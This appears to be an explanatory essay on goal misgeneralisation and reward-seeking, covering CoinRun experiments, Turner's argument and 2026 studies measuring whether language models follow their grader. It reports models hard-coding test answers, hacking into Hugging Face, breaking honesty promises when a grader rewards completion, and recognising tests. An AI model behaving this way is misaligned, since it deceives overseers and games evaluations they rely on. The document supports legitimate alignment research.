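Goal misgeneralisation differs from ordinary incompetence because the agent keeps its skills. Langosco and colleagues formalised this distinction by asking whether some goal explains the agent's behaviour better than an aimless policy. In a small grid world, their formula gave a 99.99% probability that an agent heading for the goal's old position was pursuing some goal, compared with 7% for an agent that got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation is impractical in large environments, where a person has to judge from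 the agent's behaviour whether it is pursuing a goal.

When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent went for the coin much more reliably. An agent that always ran right could still have averaged at least 9.8 points out of ten across all the training levels, so a small loss of reward was enough to change what the agent learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with the coin placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find it anywhere in new levels.

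Variety was less effective in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. The cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and the agent later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent learned to pursue the coin after further practice in levels where the coin had moved and no reward information was given. A developer doesn't have to score the new levels, but still has to realise that the coin's position might matter.

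### Other goals that fit the training

Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a substitute goal when the substitute is simpler than the intended goal or provides more frequent feedback. Their keys-and-chests game shows the second case. The agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In new levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent treated keys as a goal in themselves and went out of its way to collect ones it could never use.

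Sometimes the reward doesn't determine the right behaviour in a new situation. In another maze, the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. When later given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward had never distinguished colour from shape, so a person who read "ten points for the yellow line" would not know which choice to expect.

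The CoinRun agent also had a second network, called a critic, which learned to predict future reward and guided the policy's training. Langosco and colleagues showed the critic 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a coin. Its predictions were much higher near the end of a level, and the coin had no discernible effect on them.

The critic and the policy had learned different substitute goals. The researchers replaced the end wall with one that the agent could walk through. The critic assigned its highest values to positions just before the wall, but the agent walked through it and kept going right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. Someone who inspected only the critic would have concluded that the agent was trying to reach the wall.

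### Turner's argument

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that trained agents generally do not aim for reward. The forum post *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* discusses his claim and distinguishes the state an agent tries to bring about from the measure used to judge its success during training. Once training has ended, only the first still guides the agent's actions.

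Turner's reasoning starts from the fact that, during training, reward strengthens whatever computations came before it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The robot's computations at that moment are probably about rubbish, bins and how to move its arm, so the reward strengthens those. It doesn't strengthen computations about the button unless they were already helping to choose the robot's actions.

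He also rejects the argument that selecting for high reward must produce an agent that wants reward. If the robot is rewarded only when rubbish reaches a red bin, training selects just as strongly for reaching red bins. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet people pursue food and friendship rather than as many descendants as possible. An intelligent robot that aimed to put rubbish away might avoid pressing its own button, because doing so could change its aim and leave the rubbish where it was.

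On this view, a reward function is a training tool and does not describe the agent's values. An engineer can read a reward tree to see which behaviour training will strengthen, but still has to find out what goal the agent acquires.

The CoinRun result supports part of the argument, since the agent pursued neither the coin nor reward itself. Critics have disputed how widely the argument applies. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports the pseudonymous writer Gwern's objection that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize for reward. Turner had limited his analysis mainly to algorithms that update a policy directly, as in the formula above, and Gwern's objection is strongest for agents that plan.

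Language models are trained on text about rewards, graders and AI training before reinforcement learning begins. They may already produce reasoning about what will score well, which reinforcement learning can then strengthen. Turner has accepted this point and now considers reward-directed behaviour more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that standard training will not produce a system that reliably chooses a higher reward signal over a completed task and interferes with the signal to get it.

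### Seeking reward and exploiting it

Some of the disagreement comes from using one term for two things. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates reward-hacking, in which a model gets high reward through actions its designers did not intend, from reward-seeking, in which it reasons about what will get high reward and acts accordingly. Either can occur without the other:

| | Unintended behaviour that scores well | Intended behaviour |
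|---|---|---|
| Reasons about what will score well | Hard-codes the answers to software tests because this will raise its score | Solves the task because a grader would probably catch cheating |
| Does not reason about the score | A boat in a video game spins in circles and collects points | Solves the task |

The models in the right-hand column behave identically while a competent grader is checking them. Without the grader, the model that solved the task to avoid being caught no longer has that reason to solve it. Meinke cites an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Training had presumably never rewarded that action, and he attributes it to a general pursuit of high scores.

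### Measuring whose preference a model follows

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested for reward-seeking by changing what models believed about their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. They studied snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3, a language model that reasons before it answers. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

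For each snapshot, the researchers made two copies. They trained one on invented articles, memos and other documents describing a grader that favoured one style of computer code and users who favoured another. The other copy trained on documents with the preferences reversed. Each copy saw roughly 9,200 documents, which described what the grader and users liked but not how AI models responded. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and measured how often each used a given style:

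$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

$R_1$ is how often a copy of the model uses the style when it believes the grader favours that style, and $R_2$ is how often it does so when it believes the grader opposes it. A positive $R_1 - R_2$ means that the model shifts its style towards what it believes the grader prefers.

The documents need to describe opposing preferences because, in early experiments, models that read about only one party's preference inferred that everyone else shared it. A model that adopted the grader's favourite style might then have been trying to please users. Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 did this and submitted the code that users preferred.

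To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

Across 14 coding evaluations, o3 snapshots from later in training sided more with the grader, although the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. Preferences between the other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

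In a further experiment with a more serious choice, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The documents described either a grader that rewarded completing the task and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty, or the reverse. The values in the last column were calculated by applying the formula to the rounded percentages.

| Stage of training | Broke promise when grader rewarded completion | Broke promise when grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
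|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Before it was shown any documents, the late snapshot broke the promise about 87% of the time. After it was shown documents saying that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept the promise nearly every time, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leaders preferred completing the task. Its honesty therefore depended heavily on what it was told the grader rewarded.

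Training a model to cheat on tests also made it follow the grader's preference more. For gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards that preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results show that a language model can learn to follow its grader, but they don't establish how common this is. The training-stage comparison covers a single run, without the safety training a released model would receive. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with public snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. The two models may have differed in size, amount of training or training tasks.

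The o3 results also don't contradict Turner's narrower prediction. The snapshots wrote code and completed tasks in the way they believed the grader preferred, which is different from abandoning a task to interfere with the reward signal.

### When reward-seeking spreads

Varied training helped the CoinRun agent because going right stopped working in some levels. But it may encourage reward-seeking, which works wherever there is a grader. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 training episodes, split evenly across environments. A habit that is useful in only one environment can be reinforced in up to 1,000 episodes if there are ten environments, but in only about ten episodes if there are 1,000. Working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all 10,000 episodes either way.

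The forum post *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to show that sufficiently diverse training can make reward-seeking dominate even when it is very rare at the start. In the model, each tenfold drop in the starting probability of reward-seeking can be offset by multiplying the diversity by a roughly fixed factor. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also emphasises the starting point, because strategies that are already common get more opportunities to be reinforced.

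Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) proposes a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several training set-ups and models. They want to use such measurements to test the so far mostly qualitative arguments about how traits spread.

Reward-seeking and trying to do what the user wants can both get high reward across environments, provided the grader rewards what the user wants. When the grader makes a mistake, reward-seeking gets more reward because it follows the grader. Correcting errors in a readable reward therefore removes some of the pressure towards reward-seeking. It can't remove a reward-seeking strategy that the model already has, because a perfectly accurate grader would reward both strategies equally.

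### Agents that consult the reward when they act

The agents that flew the simulated jets are an exception. They had no trained policy, only a planner that looked for the ten actions with the highest predicted reward:

$$\text{plan} = \arg\max_{a_1,\ldots,a_{10}} \sum_{t=1}^{10} r(\hat{s}_t, a_t, \hat{s}_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the learned reward and each $\hat{s}$ is a predicted state. If an engineer changes a leaf of the reward tree, the planner uses the new value at its next decision, without retraining. An agent built this way pursues the reward in the tree by construction, so someone who has read the tree knows what the agent is trying to achieve.

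The agent can still fall short of that goal, because its search is limited and its predictions may be wrong about manoeuvres that were rare in the random flying it learned from. The planner may then choose a plan because of a prediction error, and the jet won't earn the predicted reward. Faults in the reward still matter just as much, because the planner searches for behaviour that scores well.

In a CoinRun level, a planner with the correct reward and accurate predictions would head for the coin wherever it was, provided the coin was close enough for a plan to reach it. For more distant goals, many planners add a learned estimate of the reward that will follow the last step of the plan. The CoinRun critic, an estimate of this kind, had learned to value the wrong thing. A planner that relied on it could head for the end wall even with the correct reward. Turner similarly accepts that an idealised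 planner would pursue reward but doubts that a search guided by a neural network's estimates would.

Language models can also use a reward when they act, by generating several responses and returning the one that the reward model scores highest. The reward then determines the final choice, but only among the responses that the trained network generates.

Most language models trained with human feedback write one response without using the reward model. Whatever goals they have are in their trained weights, so editing a rubric after training has no effect until someone trains the model again.

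### Testing the agent itself

A readable reward can help someone design tests of the agent. The tree contains everything that should affect the reward, so the tester can list other things that stayed the same in training, or always changed together with something in the tree, and then vary them independently. In CoinRun, this means moving the coin away from the wall.

A CoinRun agent that runs skilfully past the coin earns no reward, which shows that it is not pursuing the goal in its reward. But tests in changed environments can only cover differences that someone has thought of, so an agent may have learned an unintended goal that produces the same behaviour as the intended one in every test.

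Changing the environment is less informative when a model can recognise a test. Højmark and colleagues partly avoided this problem by training the model to change its beliefs, but their method requires access to the weights and a good guess about whose preferences might matter.

A model's written reasoning gives some direct evidence about its goals. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 snapshots mentioned their graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so reading the reasoning alone would miss some cases.

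Researchers can also examine the network's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic used a monitor on Claude Opus 4.8 that detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found an internal representation of the grader. Suppressing it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, which is stronger evidence than a correlation that the representation affected what the model did.

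For small control tasks, the policy can be a decision tree, as in the work on bridges and heat pumps. An engineer can then read what the agent will do in any state, including states that never occurred in training. If the agent had learned to go right without checking for the coin, the engineer could see this in the tree before the agent entered a new level.
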